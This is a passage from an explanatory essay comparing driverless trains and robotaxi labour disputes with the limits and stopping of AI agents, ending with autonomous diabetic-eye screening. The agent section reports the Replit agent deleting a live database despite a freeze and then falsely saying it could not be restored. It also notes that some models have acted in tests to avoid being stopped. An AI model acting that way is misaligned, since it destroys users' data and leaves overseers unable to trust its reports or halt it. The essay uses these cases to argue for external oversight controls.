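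The line stayed open throughout the project. Crews had to avoid interrupting train traffic, so they worked at night in three-hour shifts, on up to 100 sites at once. Individual stations closed while new concrete set, and passengers used the next one along. Driverless trains then joined the line a few at a time, and by March 2012 they made up 22 of its 50 trains.

The whole upgrade cost about €600 million, two thirds of it for new trains. RATP expected automation to cut the cost of running each car by 30% per kilometre and to repay the extra investment within ten years. Under its arrangement with the transport authority, RATP runs the automated line until 2039 and recovers its investment from the savings. RATP therefore both employed the drivers and gained from removing them, which made it much easier to use some of the gain to look after them.

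The drivers also had bargaining power, since a strike could shut the busiest line in the city, and automation took that power away. During the long Paris transport strike of 2019–20, the two driverless lines, 1 and 14, kept running while most of the others barely did. Passengers were glad, but a driver on another line could reasonably see it as a warning.

### What a new taxi company can't promise

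Waymo has no other lines to move displaced taxi drivers to. Most of the people who could lose work are independent contractors driving for Uber or Lyft, so Waymo doesn't employ them and nobody will dismiss them. *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the unions' argument that robotaxis displace drivers by reducing demand for their trips. A driver would wait longer for trips and earn less per hour, and might eventually quit. There is no list of 250 affected drivers to negotiate over, and no company has to negotiate.

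A strike wouldn't help rideshare drivers much either, because their passengers would take robotaxis instead. New York's lift operators had more leverage in 1945 because they could keep people out of their offices by striking.

A robotaxi company could still pay for a settlement. The Star's *Robotaxis could see ‘public backlash’ amid job loss fears, study says* (2026) cites a World Economic Forum estimate that retraining costs an average of $24,000 per displaced worker. If a full-time driver provides 5,000 rides a year and robotaxis take over exactly those rides, a levy of $1 a ride would cover the driver's retraining in 4.8 years. At its September 2026 rate, Waymo provides about 18 million rides a year in California, which on the same assumption is the work of about 3,600 full-time drivers.

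That cost doesn't look prohibitive. Deciding who qualifies would be harder, because many drivers work part-time and for several apps, and retraining doesn't replace the income lost in the meantime. More than 800,000 Californians drive for services like Uber and Lyft, so drivers have probably lost little work so far compared with what they fear losing. Rogelberg cites a Goldman Sachs projection that robotaxis will have about 8% of the US rideshare market by 2030, up from less than 1% in 2025. Most drivers would still have work then, but those in the first few robotaxi cities could lose far more than 8% of their work.

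### New lines and abandoned conversions

Most driverless systems never needed a settlement like the one in Paris. When Tampa opened its airport train between the terminal and the gates in 1971, there were no train drivers to replace. The same is true of most driverless metros, because very little of their growth has come from converting existing lines. A new line may take passengers from the buses, and some bus drivers may eventually lose their jobs, but they can't easily trace that loss to the trains being driverless.

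Cities have also abandoned conversions. Helsinki signed a contract with Siemens in 2008 to make its metro driverless, but its transport operator cancelled it in early 2015 after years of delays and disputes over cost. By then the city was building an extension with shorter platforms because it had assumed driverless trains could run closer together, so it ended up with shorter trains that still had drivers.

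London never signed a contract for driverless Underground trains. Its unions opposed them and threatened to strike, but Transport for London also objected that the conversion would cost billions of pounds and be poor value. The difficulty of converting an old railway was the main obstacle in Helsinki and a large one in London. Neither case shows passengers rejecting driverless trains. The two cases suggest that Paris was unusual in having an operator that could handle the engineering and the labour settlement together.

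### Four disputes over robotaxis

Robotaxis usually enter cities that already have thousands of drivers. In 2026 that led to disputes in several parts of the United States:

| Place | What opponents wanted | Who could decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | An end to testing, or a driver in every car | City and state | Waymo's test permits lapsed |
| Minneapolis | A paid human monitor in every car | Unclear | The council passed the rule and the mayor vetoed it |
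| San Diego | City control over robotaxis | State | Waymo opened to the public |
| Massachusetts | Protection from economic and safety risks | Unclear | Unions rallied, and several groups testified to a committee |

In January, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed allowing commercial robotaxi pilots everywhere in the state except New York City. She withdrew the plan a month later (Popa, 2026, *New York City has defeated Waymo*). The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents more than 20,000 of the city's drivers, had objected even though the plan excluded the city, arguing that drivers who lost work upstate would come there to look for it (Transport Topics, *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion*).

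The Independent Drivers Guild went further and asked for a law requiring a human driver behind the wheel of every vehicle, together with a study of the effects on the state (WGY's *Hochul Removes Self-Driving Car Expansion From State Budget* (2026)). Waymo replied that thousands of New Yorkers had used its cars elsewhere and wanted them at home. Streetsblog also mentions street safety advocates among the sceptics.

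Waymo's tests of eight cars in parts of Brooklyn and Manhattan then ended when its permits expired on 31 March, according to The City's *Waymo’s Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire* (2026). The Transport Workers Union, which had called for an end to testing, reported that the city's transport department had declined to renew the permits.

By September, though, Tesla's Cybercabs were driving around Manhattan and Brooklyn without a permit. The city classed their system as supervised rather than autonomous because the cars had a steering wheel and a person in the driver's seat (Khalifeh, 2026, *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*). Waymo's test cars had carried a person too, so the city's control over a company depends partly on how the company describes its software's purpose to officials.

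Minneapolis came closest to writing the drivers' demand into law. Four council members proposed that companies obtain a city licence and that every robotaxi carry a licensed driver, who would be paid at least the minimum wage and have immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator. The rule would have taken effect in October 2027, which supporters said would leave time to study the cars. It advanced from committee 7 to 4, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026), and the council passed it on 1 October.

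Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it and defended his decision on television the next day (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). His office had called the rule "a back door ban" that would tempt the state to overrule the city. On 15 October the council voted 7–5 to override the veto, two short of the nine votes it needed (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*). Supporters promised to try again, and neighbouring St Paul ordered a study of possible rules on safety, data and worker protection (MPR News, 2026, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*).

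Waymo also called the rule a "de facto ban", and the costs support that description. If a monitor earned $16 an hour, roughly the city's minimum wage, and the car gave two rides an hour, the monitor would add $8 to the cost of each ride. The company would be paying for a driver as well as the equipment meant to replace one. Supporters could accept this and still favour the rule, because one of its purposes was to keep drivers in work.

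In Massachusetts, drivers' unions rallied against Waymo in October, and several groups warned a transportation committee about economic and safety risks (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*). In 2024, the state's voters had given rideshare drivers the right to unionise, which lets them bargain with companies like Uber and Lyft but not with a company that has no drivers.

### What each side wants

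Two speakers at the Minneapolis hearing talked about being able to earn a living, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026). Abdurshad Mohammed, an Uber and Lyft driver, told the council that his earnings paid for his family's rent and groceries and went to local businesses. Justin Salisbury, a blind resident, said drivers had suddenly cancelled his rides, and he wondered whether his disability was the reason. He said other blind people also struggled to get rides, especially those with service animals, and that poor transport keeps disabled people out of jobs.

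A robotaxi won't refuse a passenger because of a guide dog. But it can't help someone to the door or fold a wheelchair, so not all disabled riders would benefit. A city could also deal with refusals by penalising drivers, though this is difficult to enforce when a driver can cancel without giving a reason.

Robotaxi supporters at the hearing cited Waymo's injury figures and complained about human drivers who break traffic laws. Opponents described the cars' mistakes. One speaker said her Tesla had started to steer her into a 15-foot ditch at some roadworks, but that car needs a driver, so its error is weak evidence about a Waymo. Council member Robin Wonsley, who co-wrote the rule, raised the much more relevant problem of robotaxis blocking emergency crews and illegally passing school buses.

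Some critics object to robotaxis even if they are safer. Kuntzman (2026), in *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo' Traffic*, accepts that they may be safer but argues that they would make New York's streets less livable by adding traffic. In San Diego, Hatlestad (2026), in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, makes a climate group's case for safer streets, better public transport and more public accountability instead of continued dependence on cars. Neither safer cars nor a job guarantee for taxi drivers would resolve these objections.

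### Who holds the permit

Two state agencies control robotaxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company's cars may run without a driver, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. California cities license ordinary taxis, but the state put robotaxis under the commission, which also regulates Uber and Lyft.

A city can protest to the commission, as San Diego's transit board did when it asked for some local control. Sean Elo-Rivera, a council member who chairs the board's taxi committee, said the city should work out how robotaxis would operate "from a safety and worker perspective". Waymo still received its final approval in August, according to *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026).

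In September, San Diego council members appeared with transport workers, labour leaders and community advocates to discuss the expansion (KPBS's *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The council had no legal power to do more than urge the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate, which it then did in a unanimous resolution (Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026).

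So the strength of local opposition can't fully explain why New York kept Waymo out and San Diego didn't, because San Diego's council was firmly united against it. But New York City requires its own testing permit as well as the state's, and a taxi commission licence for carrying passengers, according to NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City*. Its officials only had to let a permit lapse to keep Waymo out. Minnesota has no specific law on driverless cars. Some Minneapolis council members think this makes the cars legal, while a state senator drafting a bill believes existing law already forbids them.

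Cities object to state control because they deal with many of the consequences. If a robotaxi stops on the tracks of San Diego's trolley, the transit agency has to explain the delay to its passengers but has no say over the car's permit. Local transport officials called again for local control in November, after an incident at a trolley station and California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

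The state has a reasonable case too. Los Angeles County alone has 88 cities, and a taxi ride can easily cross several. If each city could set its own technical standards, a car might become illegal partway through a trip. A city could also use safety rules to protect its taxi firms from competition. But these are mainly arguments for common vehicle standards. The state could keep those and still let cities decide where robotaxis pick people up, which streets near stations they avoid, and what data companies must share.

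### A metro belongs to somebody the public can blame

A public body usually chooses a metro's route, arranges the funding and answers for the service. In Paris, the regional transport authority approved the automation of Line 1, and a state-owned operator carried it out. In Kuala Lumpur, the government could dismiss the metro company's chairman two days after a collision. San Diego's council, by contrast, can't dismiss anyone at Waymo or at the agencies that regulate it.

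But public ownership doesn't guarantee local people a say. Yokohama's operator, which the city mostly owned, explained its decision to neighbourhood associations only after unattended trains were running again. California's state government is accountable to the voters who elect the governor and legislature, but San Diego has only about one in 28 of the state's residents. Even if all of them cared about robotaxis, they couldn't decide a state election on the issue.

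A metro also gives residents a fairly clear bargain, in which their taxes and fares pay for a service that the public controls. Residents who never take a robotaxi get no such bargain, although they may gain from safer driving.

### Who expects to gain and lose

UC San Diego's *Americans Don’t Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* describes an analysis of a Pew survey of 4,631 US adults. About 85% said widespread use of driverless cars would lead to job losses among ride-hailing and delivery drivers. More than 46% thought it would widen the gap between rich and poor, compared with about 6% who thought it would narrow it. More than 62% said they would probably or definitely not want to ride in one.

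Behram Wali, who led the study, told reporters that ignoring these fears could lead to a public backlash. He recommends retraining, stronger social safety nets and programmes to give everyone access to the cars. But Pew collected the answers in November 2021, when hardly anyone had seen a robotaxi, so they are evidence of what people expected and can't show what caused the disputes of 2026.

The study also gives reason to doubt that economic fears make people refuse to ride. People who had more education or income, or who knew more about the cars, tended to be more willing to ride but also more likely to expect job losses and inequality. And if 85% of the sample expected job losses and about 62% didn't want to ride, more than a fifth must have expected job losses without ruling out a ride. Because so many people expected job losses, that belief can't explain much of the difference between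 supporters and opponents.

People can enjoy a service and still think it treats workers unfairly. Someone may take a Waymo home and vote for a council member who wants to restrict it. Fears about jobs may therefore affect whether governments allow robotaxis more than how many people ride them, which would help explain why robotaxi politics became more hostile in some cities while ridership grew.

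### Are safety arguments really about jobs?

One explanation for the backlash is that opponents talk about safety because it sounds less self-interested than protecting their income. Another is that safety, jobs and control of the streets are separate grievances, held by different people who happen to oppose the same company.

Some evidence fits the first explanation. Sam Schwartz, a former New York traffic commissioner who once drove a taxi, leads a research team that published a report in July claiming that Waymos were less safe than the city's for-hire vehicles. The team retracted it after Waymo pointed out serious flaws. The revised version found that Waymos had 62% fewer injury crashes and 87% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, but Schwartz said there were "still problems" (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). An opponent whose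 view barely changes when the safety evidence reverses may have another reason for it, though not necessarily income. Schwartz had just co-written a novel about terrorists hijacking self-driving cars, a danger that crash statistics don't measure.

Public hearings are hard to interpret. Futurism's *Revving Up* describes how a San Francisco hearing on a mass stoppage of Waymo cars became a rallying point for labour activists, rideshare drivers and worried residents. The activists may have been using the breakdown to fight for jobs, or several groups with different complaints may have come to the same meeting.

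The second explanation fits the evidence better overall. Drivers' unions openly lead with their concern about income, so they have little need to disguise it. Firefighters, school districts and climate campaigners have also complained about robotaxis, though they have no driving jobs to protect. California's regulator acted against Waymo's freeway driving because its cars kept entering work zones, not to protect taxi drivers' jobs.

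Even drivers' safety arguments can be sincere. Professional drivers interviewed for *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) named lost jobs as a harm, but also the loss of someone who could step in or call the authorities if one passenger threatened another. French rail passengers, whose wages were not at stake, had much the same worry. A self-interested argument can also be correct, so a council still has to check whether the cars block ambulances, whoever raises the complaint.

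GrowSF found that strong opposition to robotaxis among San Francisco voters fell from 35% in 2023 to 16% in 2025, while robotaxis were presumably taking more work from drivers. If most voters who opposed robotaxis had done so out of fear for drivers' incomes, opposition should have grown. Drivers are a small part of the electorate, so these figures are weak evidence of what they themselves think.

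People with different grievances can still make the same demand. Opponents in both New York and Minneapolis asked for a person in every vehicle, perhaps because a paid human monitor gives a driver some work, a nervous passenger somebody who can brake, and a council time to study the cars. Because their grievances differ, a company could weaken the opposition without satisfying everyone in it. The Minneapolis rule had seven firm votes on a council of 13, so losing one supporter could have defeated it.

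A survey experiment could help to separate the two explanations. Researchers would describe a robotaxi service to a large sample and randomly vary what the company promises:

| Promise | If safety stands in for jobs | If the grievances are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Income support and retraining for drivers | Worries about safety fall too | Only worries about jobs fall |
| Independent proof of fewer injuries | Opposition hardly changes | People worried about safety soften |
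| City control over where the cars go | Opposition hardly changes | People worried about their streets soften |

The first row is the most useful, because paying drivers doesn't make a car safer. If people who hear about the payments also become less worried about crashes, some of that worry was probably about jobs. With 2,000 people hearing the promise and 2,000 not, a difference of five percentage points would be about three times the standard error, so luck would be unlikely to explain it. Researchers would need to survey drivers separately, because even a strong effect among them would hardly show in a sample of the whole public.

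A real settlement would be a better test than a hypothetical one of whether council members object only because of jobs. If Waymo offered to pay to retrain drivers in Minneapolis before the council's next attempt, and the same members still insisted on human monitors because of school buses and ambulances, it would be much harder to argue that jobs had been their only worry.

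## Whether an AI agent's task can be limited and safely stopped

People who argue about robotaxis agree that the machine's job is to drive passengers from one place to another. A company can give an AI agent almost any job that a person could do at a computer, so somebody has to decide what the agent may do before anyone can judge whether it is safe to leave unsupervised. The track mostly determines what a driverless train can do, while an agent's limits depend on which systems and accounts the company lets it use.

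### How an agent works

The core of an agent is an AI model, which by itself only produces text. A second program, often called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. If the job is paying invoices, the cycle goes like this:

1. A person sets the goal, and the harness gives the model a list of tools it may use.
2. The model chooses an action and writes it out as a request, such as looking up an invoice.
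3. The harness passes the request to the right tool, in this case the company's accounts software.
4. The result comes back, and the harness adds it to the text the model reads next.
5. The model chooses another action, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the harness ends the task.

The model can't move money unless the harness and the bank carry out its request. A company can therefore put limits in places that don't depend on the model's judgement:

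| Limit | What it means for an agent that pays invoices | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | It can pay suppliers on an approved list and nobody else | It pays the right supplier the wrong amount |
| Spending cap | It can pay at most $2,000 at a time and $100,000 a day | Many small mistakes stay under the cap |
| Test environment | It first works on a copy of the accounts, with no real money | The real accounts contain something the copy didn't |
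| Approval | A person confirms steps that would be hard to reverse | The person clicks "yes" without looking |
| Log | The harness and the bank each record every payment | Nobody reads the records until the money has gone |

Approval is the most reassuring of these, but it takes the most time. Checking 100 invoices for 30 seconds each takes 50 minutes, and people who approve nearly everything tend to stop reading carefully. Most companies will probably want to reserve approval for unusual or irreversible steps. An agent that waits for a person at those steps is more like a GoA3 train, which has an attendant on board, than a fully unattended one.

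Test environments are more useful if the company uses them again after every change, since an update can bring back an old fault. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes a tool called RAMPART, which turns problems that human or automated testers find into tests that engineers can repeat as the system changes.

Managers already distinguish between an employee's ability to do a job and their authority to do it. In *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, Neely (2026) gives the example of a brilliant analyst who doesn't get signing rights on the treasury account. Neely, who advises companies on AI, complains that most of them settle both ability and authority with a single click when they deploy an agent.

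### A batch of invoices, halted halfway

Suppose a company gives its agent 100 invoices of $1,000 each, and the agent sends two payments a minute. After 25 minutes, a manager notices that the company already paid some of these invoices last week, and stops the agent. The batch might then look like this:

| State | Invoices | What the company knows | Can it reverse the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
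| Paid | 46 | The suppliers have the money | Only if the suppliers return it |
| Accepted by the bank for 5 p.m. | 3 | The money will leave at 5 p.m. | Yes, by cancelling in time |
| Sent, with no reply from the bank | 1 | The bank may or may not have the order | Not until somebody checks |
| Not started | 50 | Nothing has happened | There is nothing to reverse |

Stopping the agent has protected $50,000, but the three payments due at 5 p.m. will still go out. To stop them, the manager has to deal with the bank before then.

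The single uncertain payment is the hardest to handle. If the manager restarts the agent and it sends the order again, the supplier may get $1,000 twice. If the agent skips it, the supplier may get nothing. Payment systems can avoid this by giving each order a unique reference and refusing a second order with the same one. The agent can then safely resend the order, whether or not the first one went through, but someone has to build this safeguard in before the agent starts.

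The 46 completed payments can't be reversed in one step, because the company, the bank and 46 suppliers all keep separate records. A single database, by contrast, can usually cancel a half-finished change and return to its earlier state. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed treating a long task as a chain of smaller steps, called a saga, in which each step is paired with another that compensates for it. For a duplicate payment, the compensating step could be a refund or a credit against the next invoice. Some actions have no good compensating step. An agent that has emailed confidential prices to a customer can send an apology, but the customer still knows the prices.

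The manager would have avoided the uncertain row if the agent had finished its current payment, waited for the bank's reply and then stopped. Similarly, a train on Paris Line 1 usually continues to the next station after a passenger raises the alarm. But finishing the current step would be a mistake if that step were the harmful one, such as deleting a customer's files. A company therefore needs both a way to stop the agent after its current step and a way to stop it immediately, and the person using them needs to know which is which.

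How much damage an agent does before it stops depends largely on its speed. If it takes r actions a minute, and t minutes pass between the first wrong action and the stop, the number of actions in that time is

n = rt

The payments an agent makes before someone stops it are like the distance a train travels before its brakes take hold. At two payments a minute, a manager who needs five minutes to notice and react lets through 10 payments, or $10,000. At 20 a minute, the whole batch would go out in that time. Keeping the agent to the slower rate adds 45 minutes to this company's batch, which hardly matters for invoices.

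### Where it is safe to stop

A train can stop safely almost anywhere on its line, while a robotaxi can stop safely at a quiet kerb but not on a tramway. Whether an AI agent can stop safely depends on which step of its task it has reached, and a person watching from outside may have no easy way to tell.

An agent that processes invoices can stop for hours between two of them, and the worst result is probably a late fee. An agent that is stopped while moving customer records from an old system to a new one may leave half of them in each, so that staff can't rely on either. An agent that continuously adjusts the cooling in a data center needs a fallback, perhaps a simple thermostat, because otherwise nothing would control the cooling once the agent stopped.

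No single safe state works for every task an agent might do, but designers can often create one for a particular task. They can divide the work into steps that each leave everything in order, save progress after every step, and keep irreversible actions until last. Railways also had to build their safe state, but one signalling system covers every train on a line. An agent's safe stopping points depend on the task, so those designed for paying invoices don't help an agent that moves records.

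### One error in a thousand steps

A long task can easily take an agent 1,000 steps. If each step has a probability p of going wrong, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent makes errors independently at a rate of one per 1,000 steps, its chance of making at least one error in a 1,000-step task is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agent ten times as reliable would still make an error in about 9.5% of such tasks. Reducing that to 1% would require an error rate of about one per 100,000 steps.

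Many errors do no harm. An agent that opens the wrong file can close it and open another. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 steps are irreversible. The chance of an error in at least one of those is 4.9%, and if a person checks all 50 and catches nine errors in ten, it falls to 0.5%. A company can therefore reduce its risk more by identifying and checking the irreversible steps than by using a model that makes half as many mistakes.

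The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. An agent may correct an earlier error when it reads the result, in which case 63% is too high an estimate of failed tasks. But an early mistake can also cause later ones. An agent that misreads which column holds the amount may get every payment in the batch wrong. If errors cluster in this way, more tasks finish without any for the same average number of errors, but the tasks that go wrong contain many more.

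Clustered errors are more worrying when many agents use the same model. Imagine that 1,000 companies receive an invoice in an unfamiliar format on the same day, and that each company's agent has a one in 1,000 chance of paying the wrong amount. If the errors are independent, about one company will pay the wrong amount, and the chance of more than five doing so is less than 0.1%. If the agents all misread the format in the same way, there is a one in 1,000 chance that every company pays the wrong amount, and otherwise none do. The average is one wrong payment in both cases, but an insurer would much rather cover the independent errors.

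Real agents fall somewhere in between, because companies give them different instructions and tools, and the same model can answer the same question differently. Still, they closely resemble a robotaxi fleet with one shared fault. Agents are harder to deal with because no single company runs them all. Waymo ran all its cars and could take them off freeways, whereas 1,000 companies would each have to discover the fault and stop their own agents. The model's supplier could cut everyone off at once, but that would halt agents in the middle of thousands of unrelated tasks, many at a bad place to stop.

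Shared errors also make it less effective to have one agent check another. Suppose the first agent makes an error in one invoice out of 100 and the second misses one error in 100. If their mistakes are independent, one invoice in 10,000 will still be wrong after the check. If they share a model and the second misses half of the first one's errors, one in 200 will be. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argues that no model should be responsible for verifying its own work or be the only one an important outcome depends on.

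Using a different company's model helps, though perhaps less than one might hope. In 2025 Kim, Garg and colleagues found that on one set of tests, when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Where possible, a check that doesn't use a language model may be better. A few lines of ordinary software can block a second payment for the same invoice number, and unusual wording in the invoice won't make them fail.

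### The agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. After he told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent's messages also wrongly stated that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

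The case is unusually well documented because Lemkin published the agent's messages as he worked, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted the data. One message attributed the deletion to panic, but this is weak evidence of the cause, since a model can produce a plausible but inaccurate account of its behaviour.

The more useful explanation is that the agent had permission to change the live data while it was still developing the application. Lemkin's freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and nothing outside the model enforced it. A railway would have the same weakness if it relied on an instruction to the driving software not to pass a red signal.

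Masad's main fix was to separate the development database from the live one automatically, so that an agent's mistakes during development would not affect live data. Replit also worked on making projects easier to restore and on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything. These measures would have helped even if the model had stayed the same. They also didn't require anyone to find out why the model had run that command, which mattered because nobody could test the model the way Yokohama's engineers tested the broken cable.

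Models have improved a great deal since then, and a single case doesn't show how often agents cause damage. But a better model with the same access could still have deleted the database, though it would have been less likely to. Anyone who has to stop an agent especially needs to know what it has done, and the false statement about restoring the data shows why they shouldn't have to rely on the agent's own description.

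### Microsoft's rules and Nadella's brake

Microsoft released a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September 2026, after what Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей*, describes as a series of incidents with rogue agents. The draft runs to 37 pages, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. It ranks its own rules above the policies of the business that deploys a model, and those policies above the preferences of users. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, picks out the rules that matter most for agents:

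- A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown.
- Autonomous work has an agreed stopping condition, after which the model needs new authorisation to continue or restart.
- A model with access to a computer system should have only the privileges it needs.
- It should show people any operation with lasting effects before running it.
- It must not hide the record of its actions from human auditors.
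- Text from tools, files, websites and other AI systems has no authority over it by default.
- It must fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code.

The last rule resembles the fail-safe principle on railways. Hennis, who runs an AI governance consultancy, warns that a model that refuses to complete a job may be working as designed, and says a company's support staff should know this before its users find out.

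The rule about a stopping condition would also be useful in the invoice example. The company could authorise the agent to pay 100 specified invoices before 5 p.m. and do nothing else. An agent that finished early couldn't then look for more bills to pay.

For now the code describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave rather than how they do. In September the company wasn't using the draft to train them, and it planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, not other companies' models that Microsoft hosts or uses. A customer would need to ask which model a product uses to know whether the code applies.

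Nadella's essay of 10 October starts from the more pessimistic assumption that the model is already compromised. He argues that engineers could trace the behaviour of older software to particular lines of code, but can't trace a model's output to particular training data or internal settings. He therefore wants companies to treat models like powerful employees, who may make mistakes or come under an attacker's influence even if they mean no harm. One of his principles, which he compares to an emergency brake, is that somebody with authority should always be able to "pause or shut down a model mid-task".

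He thinks the controls on what a model can access and do must sit outside the model. He draws on a 1970s security principle that a program shouldn't be able to bypass or alter the mechanism that enforces its permissions. Railways did much the same when they separated automatic driving from automatic protection.

Under Microsoft's code, the model should accept being stopped, while Nadella's essay calls for a stop that works whether or not the model accepts it. The two are compatible, but a company should rely more on the kind of stop Nadella wants. A cooperative model is still useful because it can finish the current payment and leave the accounts in order. An outside control that cuts the connection may leave it unclear whether a payment went through.

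Companies can already buy something like the outside control. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce. An operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs to act. MuleSoft claims that the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Blocking credentials should prevent new payments, but it can't recall a payment order the bank has already accepted.

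Axios also mentions a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid licence. This is closer to how a metro works. A train's permission to move runs out within seconds unless the control system renews it, so, unlike with an emergency brake, the train stops even if nobody notices a problem. But an expired licence would stop every task on the chip, including any that were unsafe to interrupt.

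Nadella does not say who the authorised person is, which matters as much as having a stop button. A metro's control centre has staff on duty whenever trains are running. If a company's agent pays two invoices a minute overnight, it can make 840 payments while the only person who can stop it sleeps for seven hours. The daily cap would limit the loss, so it is worth having as well as a stop button. Suppliers and customers may be the first to see that something is wrong, but they usually have no way to stop the agent.

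### Can an agent have a track?

The comparison with trains is weakest when someone wants the machine to fail. AI agents read text that others may have written to mislead them, and in tests some models have acted to avoid being stopped. A metro has to cope with worn cables and slippery rails, but nobody designs those faults to defeat its brakes. Engineers can estimate how often a relay will fail, but they can't assign a fixed probability to a deliberate attack, because an attacker who finds a weakness will use it again.

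A defender of agents can reply that this argument applies only to broad agents. An agent that can only match invoices to orders and pay approved suppliers, up to a cap, is enclosed much as a train is. If the bank refuses payments to anyone not on the approved list, the agent can't pay a stranger, however badly the model misreads a document. This limit is firmer than a robotaxi's mapped area.

The reply is largely right, and it suggests a sensible design. The model can read untidy invoices and propose payments, which requires flexibility, while ordinary software decides whether each payment is allowed. Nadella calls this separating "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". A misleading invoice might still cause a wrong payment to an approved supplier, but the company would know roughly how much it could lose.

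Giving an agent more permissions makes it more useful, but it also makes the enclosure harder to check. Two permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read customer records and send email can leak the records, while an agent with only one of those permissions can't. With 10 permissions there are 45 pairs to check, and with 50 there are 1,225, not counting combinations of three or more. A company that gives an agent access to most of its software has no short list of hazards like the one for Fukuoka's subway.

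Permissions are also much easier to extend than a track. A metro operator has to plan, build and test a new line to serve another district, which usually takes years and gives many people a chance to object. A manager who wants an agent to handle refunds as well as invoices may only have to tick a box. The company could repeat the safety tests whenever somebody adds a permission, and probably should for payments, but the delay would be unpopular with the people who bought the agent to save time.

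## Where AI already acts without supervision in high-stakes work

A company that wants its AI to diagnose or prescribe usually has to persuade a regulator first, so medical approval is the closest thing AI has to the approval of a driverless railway. One medical system has given results without a doctor interpreting them since 2018, and Utah is now testing whether AI can renew prescriptions and even issue new ones.

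### A machine that looks for one disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a system called IDx-DR to look for the disease in ordinary doctors' offices. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to give a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the images. A screening goes like this:

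1. A member of the clinic's staff, with about four hours' training, takes four photographs of the patient's retinas.
2. One algorithm checks within seconds whether the pictures are good enough. If they aren't, the staff try again, if necessary after using drops to widen the pupils.
3. A second algorithm looks for signs such as tiny haemorrhages and combines them into one result.
4. Staff refer patients with more than mild disease to an eye specialist. The others should have another test in a year.

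The authorisation covers adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. This operating domain is nearly as narrow as an airport train's.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it on 900 people at ten primary care sites. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, but a reading centre in Wisconsin decided who had the disease, using wider photographs from expert photographers. The researchers could fully analyse 819 people:

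| | Had the disease | Didn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| System referred them | 173 | 65 |
| System didn't refer them | 25 | 556 |

The system found 87% of the people with the disease, against a target of 85%. The 95% confidence interval was 82% to 91%, so the true rate could be slightly below the target. It correctly cleared about 90% of the people without the disease. Most of the cases it missed were milder. Based on the photographs, it caught 37 of the 38 people whose sight was at risk, including all 16 with the most advanced form.

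Doctors miss cases too. In three earlier studies, eye specialists who examined patients directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, measured by the same standard. Comparing different studies is risky, but the machine was evidently useful even though it missed some cases.

The system missed 13% of cases in real clinics. An almost identical version had missed 3% in a laboratory test, where the graders had only the same pictures as the machine. This is a good reason to distrust benchmark scores for AI systems that nobody has tested where they will be used.

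### Why its mistakes are tolerable

The system's fallback is to refer patients to a specialist, who examines them before treating anyone, so a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary appointment. False alarms would be more common in an ordinary clinic than in the trial, which recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes. If one patient in ten had the disease, the system would find 87 of the 100 cases among 1,000 patients and wrongly refer about 84 of the other 900, so only about half of its referrals would be correct.

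The 13 patients it missed would be worse off than the 84 it wrongly referred. They should get another chance at the next yearly test, but many people with diabetes skip those tests, and a reassuring result could make these patients more likely to skip theirs.

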